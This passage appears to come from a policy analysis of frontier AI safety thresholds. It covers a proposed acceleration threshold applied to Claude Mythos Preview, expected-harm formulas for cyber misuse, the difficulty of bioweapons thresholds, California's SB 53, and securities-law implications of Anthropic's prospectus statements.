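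The researchers applied this to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores they read from a chart in Anthropic's system card. Mythos scored 161, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's rate between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been about 16.4 points a year, so progress had accelerated by a factor of 2.7, well below five. Comparing Mythos with Opus 4.6, released about two months before it, would give 3.3, but the proposal requires the faster pace to last at least three months.

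Anterola and colleagues chose a factor of five because OpenAI's framework uses that figure for its Critical threshold. They argue that this threshold can be equivalent to Anthropic's doubling if OpenAI's "several months" means three. A company progressing at five times its old pace gains four extra months of progress every month, so it gains an extra year of progress in three months. At twice the old pace, that takes a year.

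The trouble is that the proposed minimum keeps the speed and drops this equivalence, as the following calculations show.

| Pace compared with the earlier trend | Time to gain one extra year of progress | Could the proposed threshold apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2 years | No |
| 2 times | 1 year | No |
| 3 times | 6 months | No |
| 5 times | 3 months | Yes |

A company could progress at three times its old rate for years without reaching the proposed threshold. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, and Anthropic soon declared that it had met its own threshold, but neither would have triggered the proposed one. A better minimum might count the extra progress a company had made within a fixed period, such as two years. The time limit matters because even a 10% speed-up would add a year of progress over ten years.

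The proposal's clear advantage over Anthropic's policy is that it doesn't require anyone to prove that AI caused the acceleration. Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress can be dangerous whatever its cause, because defences have less time to adapt. An auditor would need only the scores, the dates and an agreed earlier rate of progress. However, the Mythos calculation used Anthropic's version of the index, which outsiders cannot fully reproduce. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower, so an auditor would need to know when each model became available internally.

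### Common thresholds for misuse

Companies' thresholds for cyberattacks are harder to compare. OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model's help would add expected harm at a severe scale. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy has had no cyber threshold since version 3.0.

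Anterola and colleagues propose translating these thresholds into expected annual harm:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts at a certain attack each year, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million. The expected annual harm is $20 million. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the success rate to 3%, expected harm would rise to $60 million, so AI would have added $40 million. The researchers then adjust for how the company releases the model. If restricting access to vetted users cut the added harm by 90%, it would fall to $4 million.

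This method would let an auditor see exactly which assumptions a company had made, but good numbers for those assumptions are hard to find. The researchers use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose many of the other values themselves, for illustration, so a company and its auditor could agree on the formula and still reach very different answers.

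For biological weapons, the researchers concluded that they could not yet set a usable minimum. They divided an attack into stages that include planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use and delivering it. Models score very well on questions about planning, but this matters little if an attacker cannot complete the physical steps. No existing test covers the whole process while also being difficult for current models and broadly supported by experts.

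An auditor could confirm that a model's result was below a set number without learning whether the model had become dangerous. In its own trials, Anthropic treated a twofold improvement in the quality of participants' protocols as a warning signal. The improvement was 1.82-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Opus 4.5, and then Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance.

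A threshold can also be clear but set too high for the law. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California law even if the harm it might cause is well below the level OpenAI designed its thresholds to prevent. Anterola and colleagues point out a similar gap for biological weapons. California could reasonably ask companies to explain how their frameworks deal with risks between the two levels.

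### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has published a prospectus for its share offering, and it stated in its November amendment that it had met its acceleration threshold. Investors could rely on that statement when deciding whether to buy shares, so this measure of progress now has legal importance beyond the company's safety policy.

The US Securities Act lets investors sue over material misstatements or omissions in the filing that registers shares for sale, which includes the prospectus. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. An AI company's safety threshold could be material if reaching it might delay products, require expensive security or attract regulation.

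Shareholders can seek compensation for their losses under securities law but not under SB 53. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's civil penalties, and the act excludes a fall in the value of shares from its definition of property damage. Shareholders' losses could be far larger than $1 million.

Securities law also makes careless forecasts risky. US law gives companies some statutory protection for forward-looking statements, but not for those made in connection with an initial public offering. This matters for Anthropic, which said it had met a threshold partly because of future models. The company would want a reasonable basis for that forecast and a record of what it knew at the time.

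But these rules do not require a company to be safe, only to avoid misleading investors. Anthropic could weaken its policy or continue development despite meeting the threshold without misleading anyone who bought shares, as long as it had clearly disclosed that it might. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission can question unclear statements before the sale and normally publish the correspondence later. They could ask, for instance, why Anthropic did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold in that model's system card, one day before it said in the prospectus that the company had met it.
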